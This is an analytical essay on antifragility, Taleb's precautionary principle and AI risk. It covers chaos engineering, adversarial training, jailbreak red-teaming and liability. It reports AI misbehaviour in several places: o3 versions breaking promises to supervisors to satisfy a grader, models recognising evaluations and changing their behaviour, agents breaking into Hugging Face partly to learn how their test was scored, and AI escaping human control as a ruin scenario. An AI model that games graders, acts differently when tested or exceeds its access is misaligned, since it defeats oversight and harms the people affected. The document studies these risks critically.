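Jin and Lee define a black swan as a large robustness gap. This is broader than the usual meaning, because excessive caution also produces a gap. An agent that turned down a safe profit of $1 million would have a gap of $1 million without causing any catastrophe.

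### Whether catastrophic failures are inevitable

Jin and Lee, adapting earlier work, state that the gap is always zero if the environment has only two states or the task has only one step. They add that for any environment with at least three states and at least two steps, one can construct a mistaken model whose best policy is catastrophically bad in reality. They conclude that black swans are inevitable in sufficiently complex AI systems.

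The one-step result holds because the allowed distortions change the size of rewards but not their order, so the agent still picks the action with the largest reward. But the result covers few real decisions, because the only randomness in this kind of model is in the move from one state to the next. Even paying a single bill takes two steps if the money might go to a fraudster.

The two-state result cannot be right as printed. The machine has only two states, working and broken, and Jin and Lee allow distortions such as the agent's underestimate of a large loss, yet the gap is $901. The result must require another condition, perhaps that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action.

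The result for larger environments must also exclude those where every outcome is harmless, since no policy can be catastrophic there. Even then, it shows only that an agent could have a harmful mistaken model, not that every agent has one. An agent with a wrong model can also still choose correctly. The agent would correctly rest the machine on the first day if it put the cost of a breakdown anywhere above $9,900, which is less than a tenth of the true cost.

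Jin and Lee also give a lower bound on the gap:

Δ ≥ c† − (δ† + ε*).

Here c† is the least amount by which the agent misjudges the value of its chosen policy, ε* is the most by which it misjudges the value of the truly best policy, and δ† is the most by which the chosen policy appears to beat the best one in the mistaken model. For the machine these are $950, $0 and $49, so the bound is $901, which equals the gap. The bound is correct, but it guarantees a gap only when c† is large, meaning the agent already misjudges its own policy badly. To justify that condition, Jin and Lee refer back to the result that someone could construct such a model, so the bound adds no evidence that real systems have one.

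The history of attacks on AI is better evidence. Researchers found that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier. They later found that similar tricks worked on physical objects, and that an attacker could plant a hidden backdoor in a model. According to Jin and Lee, people in the field considered each attack unlikely or impractical until someone demonstrated it. Further surprises are therefore likely, which is enough to justify testing after release.

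### A definition based on regret

Jin and Lee define antifragility by how the gap changes over time. Developers try out policies under their current model of the environment, update that model when they discover a new attack or failure, and then start another round. If Δₜ is the average gap during round t, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) / T.

A system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if R(T) rises. The paper suggests that few systems keep R(T) steady for long, because new threats keep accumulating.

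Average regret can fall while a system is getting worse. If the gaps in four successive rounds are 10, 2, 3 and 4, the average regret falls from 10 to 6, then 5, then 4.75, even though the gap grew in each of the last two rounds.

The definition can also miss a growing risk of disaster, because each policy's value is an average. Suppose an update saves the invoice company $50 per bill in small errors but adds a one-in-a-million chance, on each bill, of losing $10 million. The new risk costs an average of $10 per bill, so regret falls, but the worst possible loss may now be large enough to close the company.

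The definition also doesn't require disorder, so an agent that improved steadily through calm practice would count as antifragile, which is not what Taleb meant. Since nobody knows the best policy in the real environment, developers would have to compare the agent with the best model they can build. If that model has the same blind spot as the agent, the measured gap will be too small. Jin and Lee acknowledge that designing methods that reliably shrink the gap remains an open problem.

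### Breaking things on purpose

Software companies already do something close to what Jin and Lee propose. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately introduce faults into software, often while customers are using it. They decide how to measure normal service, predict that service will stay normal despite a particular fault, then introduce the fault on a small scale to check the prediction. Netflix popularized the method with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random so that its engineers have to build services that can survive the loss of any one server.

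Netflix's experience suggests that the benefits are real but limited to certain faults. The company was already using Chaos Monkey on Christmas Eve 2012, when a failure in Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, cut off many viewers for hours. In September 2014 Amazon restarted many of its machines to fix a security flaw. The restarts affected 218 of Netflix's roughly 2,700 database servers, and 22 did not come back online. Netflix, which had practised losing servers, reported that automated repairs dealt with them and that it had no downtime. But two incidents without a comparison group cannot show how much Chaos Monkey helped.

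In chaos engineering, engineers improve a service by repairing it, whereas adversarial training changes the AI model itself. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail and then train it on them. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues tested this method on a classifier of small colour photographs. The attacker in their test could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

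| Training | Unaltered photographs | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On the weaker attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On the stronger attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The figures are the share of photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. Training on the stronger attack helped against both attacks but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 8 percentage points. Training on the weaker attack worked very well against that attack but not at all against the stronger one. Later methods have achieved higher accuracy, but the experiment shows that testing a system only on the stressor it trained on can be misleading.

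In red-teaming, people or other AI systems attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the model improves only if its developer acts on the findings. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters that it had trained to block harmful requests and answers. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filtered system, four of 339 participants still got through all eight levels of the challenge.

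Jin and Lee consider adversarial training too reactive, because it usually happens between versions, and red-teaming too slow, because it depends on people. They would prefer systems that adapt continuously and perhaps automatically, but they offer no measurements showing that these do better. A developer can test each separate version before releasing it, but tests of a system that keeps changing soon go out of date. Attackers can also influence what such a system learns. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post abuse.

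### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a failure. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automated, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do the task properly, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, the two are hard to tell apart.

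*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them by training two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

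The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average, while its choices between other authorities changed much less.

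These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaved. The effect also may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so it is unclear which difference explains the result.

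If the invoice agent's developer penalised it for every copied letterhead it missed in a test, reward-seeking could undermine its training. The agent might learn to spot fraud or to spot bills that look like tests, and its test scores would improve either way. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had the related aim of finding out how their test was scored.

Jin and Lee recommend training on a wider variety of failures. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns the same reward as an honest one, so wider training may not discourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for how training makes some traits more common than others. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more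 varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

In a hypothetical training run of 10,000 attempts split evenly across 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one environment has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If there are 1,000 environments, it has only 10. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts either way, so variety strengthens it relative to the narrower habits. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was rare at the start, as long as the training was varied enough.

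This prediction about what training favours does not prove that variety always does harm. A habit of doing the task honestly would also work in every environment, and training would favour it wherever the grader caught deception. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including outside the areas used in training. It also reports that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. What a model learns from varied stress therefore depends heavily on how well the grader can distinguish good behaviour from behaviour that only looks good.

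Even a model that does not seek reward may generalise from the wrong feature of a failure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied agents trained on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how they generalised. The invoice agent might likewise learn to distrust a certain letterhead colour instead of learning to check the account number.

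Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of things a model tries, and selection depends on that variety. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposed research ideas and learned from the results of running them. Its average reward rose, but its best results did not improve, and late in training 119 of 128 sampled ideas were versions of the same two. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models' answers less varied even on questions they had not yet solved. Such a model does well on familiar problems but has fewer alternatives to try when its usual methods fail.

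### The fragility trap in military command

In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (2021), Simpson, Oosthuizen and colleagues warn that armed forces could fall into a "fragility trap" by delegating command to AI. Commanders automate routine work, such as sorting sensor data, to act faster than their opponents. Early success encourages them to automate decisions that need more judgement. The force then performs better in the situations its AI was trained for, but becomes more exposed to rare ones, such as a surprise attack that starts a major war.

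Their example is an AI that recommends deadly force with 99 per cent confidence, where an error could have irreversible strategic consequences. The stated confidence may also be wrong when it matters most. A system that sorts enemy behaviour into known categories will assign a new tactic to whichever category it most resembles, and may do so with high confidence. Enemies have a strong incentive to look for such tactics.

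The example does not show that people would do better. If officers made the same mistake 3 per cent of the time, the AI would be safer unless its errors did more damage. Simpson and colleagues accept that human commanders also struggle with novel situations. Their argument about speed is stronger. They compare two highly automated armies to the trading programs behind stock market "flash crashes", which acted too fast for people to intervene. Others usually have some time to object to an officer's mistake, but two automated systems could escalate a conflict within milliseconds.

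The need for speed can also be a reason to delegate. Simpson and colleagues would consider giving AI full control of defence against incoming hypersonic missiles, because there is no time for discussion and doing nothing would be disastrous. They would treat the decision to launch such missiles differently, because it depends more on understanding the context than on speed. Delegation therefore makes a force more fragile in some tasks and less fragile in others.

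Requiring a person's approval does not remove the danger. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which an AI filters the options before a commander sees any of them. A commander who carefully weighs three targets cannot choose a fourth option that the AI has filtered out. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. It also points out that autonomy is most useful when communications fail or decisions are urgent, which is also when the weaknesses of AI models are most dangerous and operators are most inclined to trust the models.

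As a remedy, Simpson and colleagues propose a "chaos team" that would test the AI in extreme scenarios, find out why it failed and help retrain it for harsher ones. But they warn that simulated wars reflect the assumptions of the military that designs them. A chaos team from the same military may share those assumptions, just as the three invoice checkers shared a faulty manual. Outsiders should therefore design some of the scenarios. The paper reports no experiment, and both the trap and the remedy remain untested.

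### What an experiment would have to show

Calling an AI system antifragile is justified only if an experiment shows that exposure to stressors improves its results on stressors it has not seen, without increasing its worst loss. To test the invoice agent, the company could train one copy on simulated frauds and give an identical copy the same amount of training on ordinary bills. Comparing the two would show whether the frauds had helped or whether any extra training would have done as well.

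The final test should use kinds of fraud that neither copy has encountered, because new examples of a familiar kind would show only that the training worked for the kinds it covered. Someone who did not design the training should choose the new kinds. The test bills should be mixed with ordinary ones, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour in response.

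Suppose the company tries two versions of the stress training and gets these results:

| Agent | Average loss per new fraud | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice | $400 | $5,000 |
| Mild stress training | $250 | $5,000 |
| Severe stress training | $150 | $60,000 |

Only the mild training meets both requirements. The severe training gives the lowest average, but it may have taught the agent to approve large payments that pass a few familiar checks. The company should also count any losses during training and say what improved. If the benefit disappears when someone deletes the agent's notes, the running agent has improved but its model has not.

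Madry and colleagues' experiment included the comparison that Netflix's experience lacked. Training the classifier on the stronger attack also helped against the weaker one, but both attacks made the same kind of small change to a photograph, and the classifier became less accurate on unaltered photographs. The experiment also counted wrong labels, which treats every mistake as equally serious, so it could not show how the worst loss changed.

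The worst loss is the hardest to determine by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent makes a disastrous payment in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, the company would need about 30,000 independent tests without a disaster, and it is unlikely to think of that many different frauds. A loss cap in the payment system is better evidence that the largest loss will stay at $5,000, and the company can then use the experiment mainly to test whether the average loss falls.

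## Ruin and the limits of trial and error

Trial and error works only if someone can try again after each error. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, so the victim cannot apply the lesson. With a $5,000 loss cap, the invoice company can learn from a fraud because it is still in business afterward.

### Repeated exposure

Suppose an activity carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin every year, and each year's risk is independent of the others. The chance of ruin within 50 years is

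1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395,

or 39.5 per cent. Within a hundred years it is 63 per cent. Taleb gave a homelier example in a September 2024 interview, Walker's *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*. The pleasure of one cigarette may seem to outweigh its tiny risk, but hardly anybody smokes just one, so the risk to consider is that of the habit.

Looking at only one year's expected profit can make a ruinous gamble seem worthwhile. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year. A riskier way of running its AI agents would raise that to $1.1 million but carry a 1 per cent chance each year of a loss that closes the company and wipes out that year's profit. Expected profit in the first year is $1.089 million, so the change looks like an improvement. But over 50 years the safe company earns $50 million and the risky one only about $43 million on average, because a company that closes in its tenth year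 also loses the profits of the next 40.

If the riskier method raised profits to $1.3 million instead, the 50-year average would be about $50.8 million, slightly more than the safer method would earn. An investor who owned a hundred such companies could reasonably accept the risk, since the survivors' profits would make up for the 40 or so that closed. An employee of a company that closed would get no share of those profits.

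### Averages across people and over time

The investor cares about the average across many companies, while the employee cares about what happens to one company over time. In an ergodic process, the average across companies equals the average for one company over time, but *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes this as the exception in real-world systems.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) illustrates the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the starting amount, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

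After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 are expected to have about $13,150 on average, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. About 86 per cent of players have lost money, and the average is high because a few players win enormous amounts.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) therefore proposes judging a gamble by how wealth grows over time. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) argues that how someone might fare in a parallel universe is irrelevant to their decision. Conventional economists often assume that each doubling of wealth brings the same benefit as the last, and anyone with such preferences would refuse this gamble too.

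A player can also solve the problem by betting less. Someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round gains about 0.6 per cent a round over time. Taleb similarly told Walker that he might bet a dollar on a 55 per cent chance of winning, but certainly not a million. Society cannot limit its stake in this way when a pathogen could reach everyone.

### The 2014 argument for precaution

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, extend this reasoning to public policy. They would forbid any action that might ruin a whole society or ecosystem unless its proponents show that it is nearly certain to be safe. They apply this rule only to irreversible harm that can spread through an entire system, and recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for other risks.

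"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) treats ruin as an absorbing barrier, a point at which a process stops for good. The paper measures harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm. Any nonzero chance of ruin therefore carries infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Waiting for conclusive evidence does not help, because it arrives only with the ruin itself.

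Instead of estimating probabilities, they ask whether the harm could spread and whether it has a fat tail:

| | Local harm | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | Safe | Calculated risks |
| Fat tail | Rigorous risk management | Precaution |

They add that doubts about a scientific model call for more caution. Someone who distrusts climate models should worry more about emissions, since a wider range of possible outcomes includes worse ones. Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that for threats with an indefinitely bad downside, precaution is often necessary in its own right, not just as a second-best substitute for scientific confidence.

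The rule does not apply to nuclear power, at least on a small scale, because researchers have studied its dangers closely and an accident damages a limited area. Taleb told Walker that a reactor exploding in California would not affect one in Bogotá. According to a disclosure in the 2014 paper, an American nuclear industry association paid him to lecture in 2011.

Genetically modified crops fall under the rule because their genes can spread to wild plants through cross-breeding, and nobody can then recall them. The crops also reach most people's diets, since in 2014 they made up almost 90 per cent of the maize and 94 per cent of the soybeans grown in the United States. Taleb and colleagues contrast them with traditional breeding, in which changes are gradual and harmful ones tend to die out locally. An engineered variety can cover huge areas before anyone has seen its long-term effects.

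The line between local and systemic harm is less clear than these examples suggest. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident restricted sheep farming in parts of Britain until 2012. Taleb and colleagues would apply precaution to large-scale use of nuclear power, but they do not say how large. The clearest difference between genetically modified crops and nuclear reactors is that the crops reproduce.

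### Whether modified crops could cause ruin

The Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) objects that "GMO" is not a meaningful category and that the danger falls far short of extinction. A similar criticism in Big Think accused Taleb and his co-authors of denying basic evolutionary biology.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues specify on their project's web page, *The Precautionary Principle*, that their argument is about transgenics, organisms with genes transferred from elsewhere. In a reply to the biologist Trevor Charles, published by the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), they argue that genetic engineering targets specific genes while breeding changes genes indirectly, and that the techniques do not all carry the same uncertainty.

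That is true, but gene transfer is not necessarily the most uncertain technique. The reply cites a 2004 report in which the US National Academies judged that breeding with radiation or chemical mutagens was more likely to cause unintended genetic changes than transferring a gene. Farmers have grown varieties bred with these mutagens for decades.

A gene can also spread widely without causing ruin. Maize depends on people to sow it, and a gene for tolerating a weedkiller helps a wild plant mainly where people spray that weedkiller. To cause ruin, a modified gene would have to do severe damage almost everywhere it spread, and Taleb and colleagues do not show how it would. They would reply that the dangers that matter most are those nobody has thought of.

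They also reject the demand that critics of genetically modified crops be biologists, since nobody asks a mathematician who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. Andrew Gelman, a statistician generally sympathetic to Taleb, wrote on his blog that he liked this argument (Gelman 2015). But mathematics cannot show whether a roulette wheel has a slot that kills the player. Somebody has to examine the wheel, and examining crops for a similar danger requires biology.

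Their worry about monoculture is better founded. They illustrate it with the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when a disease destroyed fields of nearly identical potatoes. But those potatoes weren't genetically engineered, so the example supports planting more varieties, engineered or not.

### Whether any tiny probability is enough

Taleb and colleagues argue that even a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin makes ruin nearly certain if people take it often enough. The chance of ruin reaches 50 per cent after about 6,900 repetitions. But the argument fails if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ruin ever happening is just under 2 per cent.

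The claim that ruin is infinitely bad is harder to defend. Almost every action carries some chance of ruin, so almost every action would have infinite expected harm, and comparing them cannot show which is worse. Even in human extinction, humanity would probably lose only a finite number of years on Earth, because the brightening Sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable.

Taleb and colleagues do not apply the claim that ruin is infinitely harmful literally. They reject the idea that scratching one's nose might end life on Earth, and they say that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not very worrying. If the harm were infinite, neither probability would be small enough to ignore.

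The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This rule applies even when the harm is finite. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people means eight expected deaths, or many more if one counts future generations. That expected loss is a reason for care, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

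### When doing nothing is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because inaction has risks too. Taleb and colleagues consider this kind of objection in the case of hunger, and compare using genetically modified crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy and point out that the United States turns more than 40 per cent of its maize into ethanol. But in comparing the crops to Russian roulette, they assume that the crops carry a risk of ruin, which is what they need to prove.

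Pandemics are a harder case, because waiting can be dangerous. The journalist Scott Patterson told Ferriss (2023), in *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, that Taleb had co-written a paper in January 2020 urging aggressive action against COVID-19. Taleb said in the same interview that the plague once took more than 300 years to reach northern England from Constantinople, while a disease can now spread around the planet in a weekend.

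Restricting travel is consistent with the 2014 paper, in which Taleb and colleagues prefer erecting barriers and removing dangers to adding new interventions. Introducing a new vaccine is less consistent with it. They say that vaccination poses no systemic risk, but they treat genetically modified crops as a systemic risk partly because nearly everyone eats them. That reason also applies to COVID-19 vaccines, which billions of people have received. One difference is that vaccines go through human trials before release, while modified foods, according to the paper, do not. But if trials justify treating the two differently, evidence can do more to settle such questions than Taleb and colleagues allow.

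Holding back new technology does not protect against an asteroid. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, in a first test of a technology that might one day prevent a catastrophe.

A sensible rule would compare the chance of ruin with and without a new technology. Suppose society faces a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin each year, and a technology would halve that chance but carries a one-off 1 per cent risk of causing ruin itself. Over ten years, the technology raises the total risk from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. Over 50 years, it lowers the total from 4.9 to 3.4 per cent. Taleb and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody knows such figures and that errors in one direction may do far more harm than errors in the other. These objections justify demanding strong evidence of the benefit, but not treating the risk of inaction as zero.

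### The barbell strategy

Taleb's barbell strategy combines extreme caution with small, speculative experiments and avoids moderate risks. In Walker's example, an investor keeps 90 per cent of a portfolio in very safe assets, such as bonds, and spreads the rest over many small bets. With $100,000, the investor loses at most $10,000 if the safe assets hold their value. If one of ten $1,000 bets returns $20,000 and the other nine fail, the portfolio grows to $110,000.

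The strategy both rules out losses from which there is no recovery and allows free experimentation where losses are capped. Avoiding ruin comes first because, as Taleb and West put it, "to do well one must first survive". An investor who held only safe assets would survive but never benefit from a lucky bet.

The rule fails if the safe part is not safe. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after its long-dated government-backed bonds lost much of their value and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Small losses can also add up. An investor who lost 10 per cent every year would have less than half the original money after seven years, so the rule needs a limit on total losses as well as on each year's.

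In technology, the rule permits experiments whose failures stay local. Taleb and colleagues point out that local failures provide information for improvement, unlike global ones. Taleb accordingly told Walker that he opposed releasing modified organisms into nature but not research on them. This distinction depends on keeping the research contained, and containment can fail. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright, in southern England, and infected cattle on nearby farms.

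### Which AI risks could be ruinous

Whether an AI failure is ruinous depends on how far the harm can spread and whether anyone can recover from it.

| Event | How far the harm spreads | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice agent pays the wrong account | The company and its suppliers | Good, if there is a loss cap |
| An agent's losses bankrupt its deployer | Mainly staff, customers and creditors | None for the company, good for the economy |
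| A fault in a popular model disrupts thousands of firms | Many industries | Usually good, once firms repair or replace it |
| Someone uses AI to create a pandemic | Potentially everyone | Possibly none |
| AI systems escape human control and improve themselves | Potentially everyone | Possibly none |

The 2014 rule does not apply when an office agent fails. Even if the failure bankrupts the company that deployed the agent, other companies can learn from it, so trial and error continues. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed an outside organisation, but people stopped it and the platform survived.

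Irreversible actions are not always ruinous. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take back every copy, but the release would be ruinous only if someone could use the model to do catastrophic and lasting damage.

A pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system could meet both conditions, because pathogens and software can copy themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the danger is already serious and warns that the race between AI companies could risk human extinction (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). As with modified crops, the comparison with Russian roulette holds only if the technology has a real chance of causing ruin.

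The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi considers it purely speculative that machines will soon build machines smarter than people, because nobody can say exactly what operations this would take. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that her argument proves too much. He quotes Taleb's remark in *The Black Swan* that anyone able to predict the wheel would already know how to build one. Häggström is right that people's inability to describe an invention in advance is poor evidence that it will not arrive, but this inability is not evidence that it will arrive soon either.

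Even a small risk from each model can add up to a large one over many models. Suppose developers train ten advanced models a year, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing an irrecoverable loss of control. The chance of at least one such loss is then about 1 per cent a year and about 39 per cent over 50 years. These figures are invented, and the real risk per model could fall as safety methods improve or rise as models become more capable.

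### Taleb's own view of AI

The 2014 paper does not mention AI. When Walker asked about AI in September 2024, Taleb said he saw no immediate reason to apply precaution to it. He argued that a robot could not climb stairs and that people could shut down their computers. He also found it strange that people who had dismissed the threat from modified crops now worried so much about AI.

Neither of his practical arguments is strong. Commercial robots could already climb stairs by then, and an AI system can do harm through computer networks without a body. Switching off one's own computer does not protect against software running on someone else's, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026.

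Walker then asked what would happen if AI could automate AI research and make itself smarter. Taleb replied, "Let's worry about it. Then you put constraints." He thought nobody could constrain research ahead of time. This fits his view that people should be free to study modified organisms but not to release them. It is harder to reconcile with the 2014 paper's warning that evidence of ruin may come too late. If a self-improving system could escape during an experiment, the research itself would carry a risk of ruin.

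Taleb's later comments on AI have concerned financial markets. In January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell sharply after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek showed a cheaper way to build AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Taleb thought investors had relied too much on a single story about Nvidia's continued dominance. Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* reports that he told Bloomberg in February 2026 that the rise in AI shares was fragile and that some software companies might go bankrupt. Taleb advises Universa, a fund that sells protection against market crashes. His two warnings are not about human survival, so they don't represent a change in his view of precaution.

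The possibility that Taleb put off considering in 2024 now worries some of the people building AI. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned about AI that improves itself without constraints, saying he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of such a process (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). His warning does not show how likely that process is. But if he is right, the constraints would have to be in place before it began, because people might be unable to impose them afterwards.

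## Objections to antifragility as a guide to technology governance

One objection to constraining AI before it causes serious harm is that societies become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a government tries to predict and prevent each danger, with resilience, in which it keeps enough wealth and knowledge in reserve to cope with whatever happens. He argued that money spent on preventing one danger can't be spent on others, and that a society that permits no errors can't learn from them. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people know which danger is coming and how to stop it, but thought they seldom do.

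### One framework, opposed policies

*The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) uses Wildavsky's reasoning to defend "permissionless innovation", in which companies may legally try new products by default, and lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection deal with any harm afterwards. Thierer argues that most algorithmic failures will be mundane and hard to foresee, so rules written in advance will restrain harmless products and still miss the harms that nobody expected. In Taleb's terms, each new product is a convex bet, because a failure does limited harm while a success may benefit millions of people.

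Like Thierer, Taleb and colleagues start from people's inability to predict, but their 2014 argument for precaution reaches the opposite default for harm that could spread everywhere. The two positions overlap in that Thierer would impose the strictest controls on some technologies, including autonomous weapons, partly because they could cause irreversible and catastrophic harm. But he expects critics to prove the danger with a cost-benefit analysis, whereas Taleb and colleagues expect the innovator to prove safety. So if no one knew a new AI model's chance of causing a catastrophe, Thierer's test would allow it and theirs would not.

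Both sides can agree that experiments are good when their losses are limited, but they disagree about whether a particular technology meets that condition. The concept of antifragility does not settle this disagreement.

### The choice of baseline

Murphy, in *The unconstrained vision of Nassim Taleb*, largely accepts the advice to limit losses and leave gains open, but asks what people should measure gains and losses against. Taleb measures them against nature or, where nature offers no guide, very old tradition, rather than against present-day practice. Murphy therefore regards him as a social engineer who wants radical change, even though the change is a return to the past.

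Whether a technology appears harmful can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the doctors at a hospital miss 50 cancers a year on scans, and an AI system would miss 30. The system appears harmful compared with perfect reading, because it misses 30 cancers, but beneficial compared with the doctors, because it misses 20 fewer than they do. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser point out in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that people often criticise AI for bias and false statements without asking how often human advisers have the same faults.

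Taleb has a good reply on curvature. The baseline cancels out of the local test, as the price of the oil option did, so people who disagree about the baseline can still agree on whether variation helps. They may still disagree about whether the losses are limited or the technology is worth having, because both judgements depend on the baseline. A regulator could at least state the baseline before a trial begins and repeat the calculation with the main alternative baseline.

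### Who pays when the system gains

The hospital's average also doesn't show that patients' interests can conflict. If doctors would have caught 10 of the 30 cancers that the AI system misses, those 10 patients are worse off, even though the hospital does better overall.

Stolyarov (2013), in *Fragile Reasoning in Nassim Taleb’s Antifragile*, raises a moral objection. Stolyarov, who supports using technology to extend human life, notes that Taleb praises the antifragility of evolution, a process that has wiped out about 99.9 per cent of all species. Taleb condemns people who become antifragile at others' expense, but Stolyarov thinks Taleb applies that principle too narrowly. The same objection applies to a policy of trial and error when the people harmed by the errors did not agree to the trial.

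Taleb's answer is "skin in the game", the rule that decision-makers should bear their own losses. In *Antifragile* he cites the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian law almost 4,000 years old, under which a builder could be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more than any inspector about what is hidden in the foundations, so the threat gives the best-informed person a reason to be careful. Taleb criticizes modern bankers for keeping their bonuses from good years and leaving taxpayers to cover the losses from a bad one.

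The rule discourages people from risking other people's safety, but it does not compensate the victims. Instead of executing the builder, a modern court can order compensation for the owner's family, though this helps only if the builder has the money.

Stolyarov objects to extending the rule to people who only give opinions. Taleb would let forecasters say what they like, but "one's portfolio needs to line up with it". Stolyarov replies that many people have no portfolio, and that the threat of a lawsuit would discourage useful ideas along with bad ones. This is a strong objection to making commentators liable for their forecasts, but a much weaker one to making a company liable for an AI agent, since the company chooses to deploy the agent and keeps the profit.

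### When the firm cannot pay

Liability works badly when a firm could do more damage than its assets would cover. Suppose a start-up with assets of $50 million can save $2 million a year by leaving out a safeguard. Without the safeguard, its agents have a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million a year, five times the saving. But the start-up can lose only its $50 million, so its expected liability is $500,000 a year, and leaving the safeguard out gives it an expected gain of $1.5 million a year. In effect, the start-up holds an option against its potential victims, who were paid nothing for it.

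Compulsory insurance would restore the incentive to install the safeguard. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million a year for the extra risk, which is more than the safeguard costs. However, the insurer would have to estimate the 1 per cent, the kind of figure Taleb distrusts. Governments have run into this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the act also caps what they owe.

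Third parties also have to show who harmed them. Hugging Face could identify OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage. But a hospital attacked by an anonymous criminal using a modified copy of a public model may find nobody to sue.

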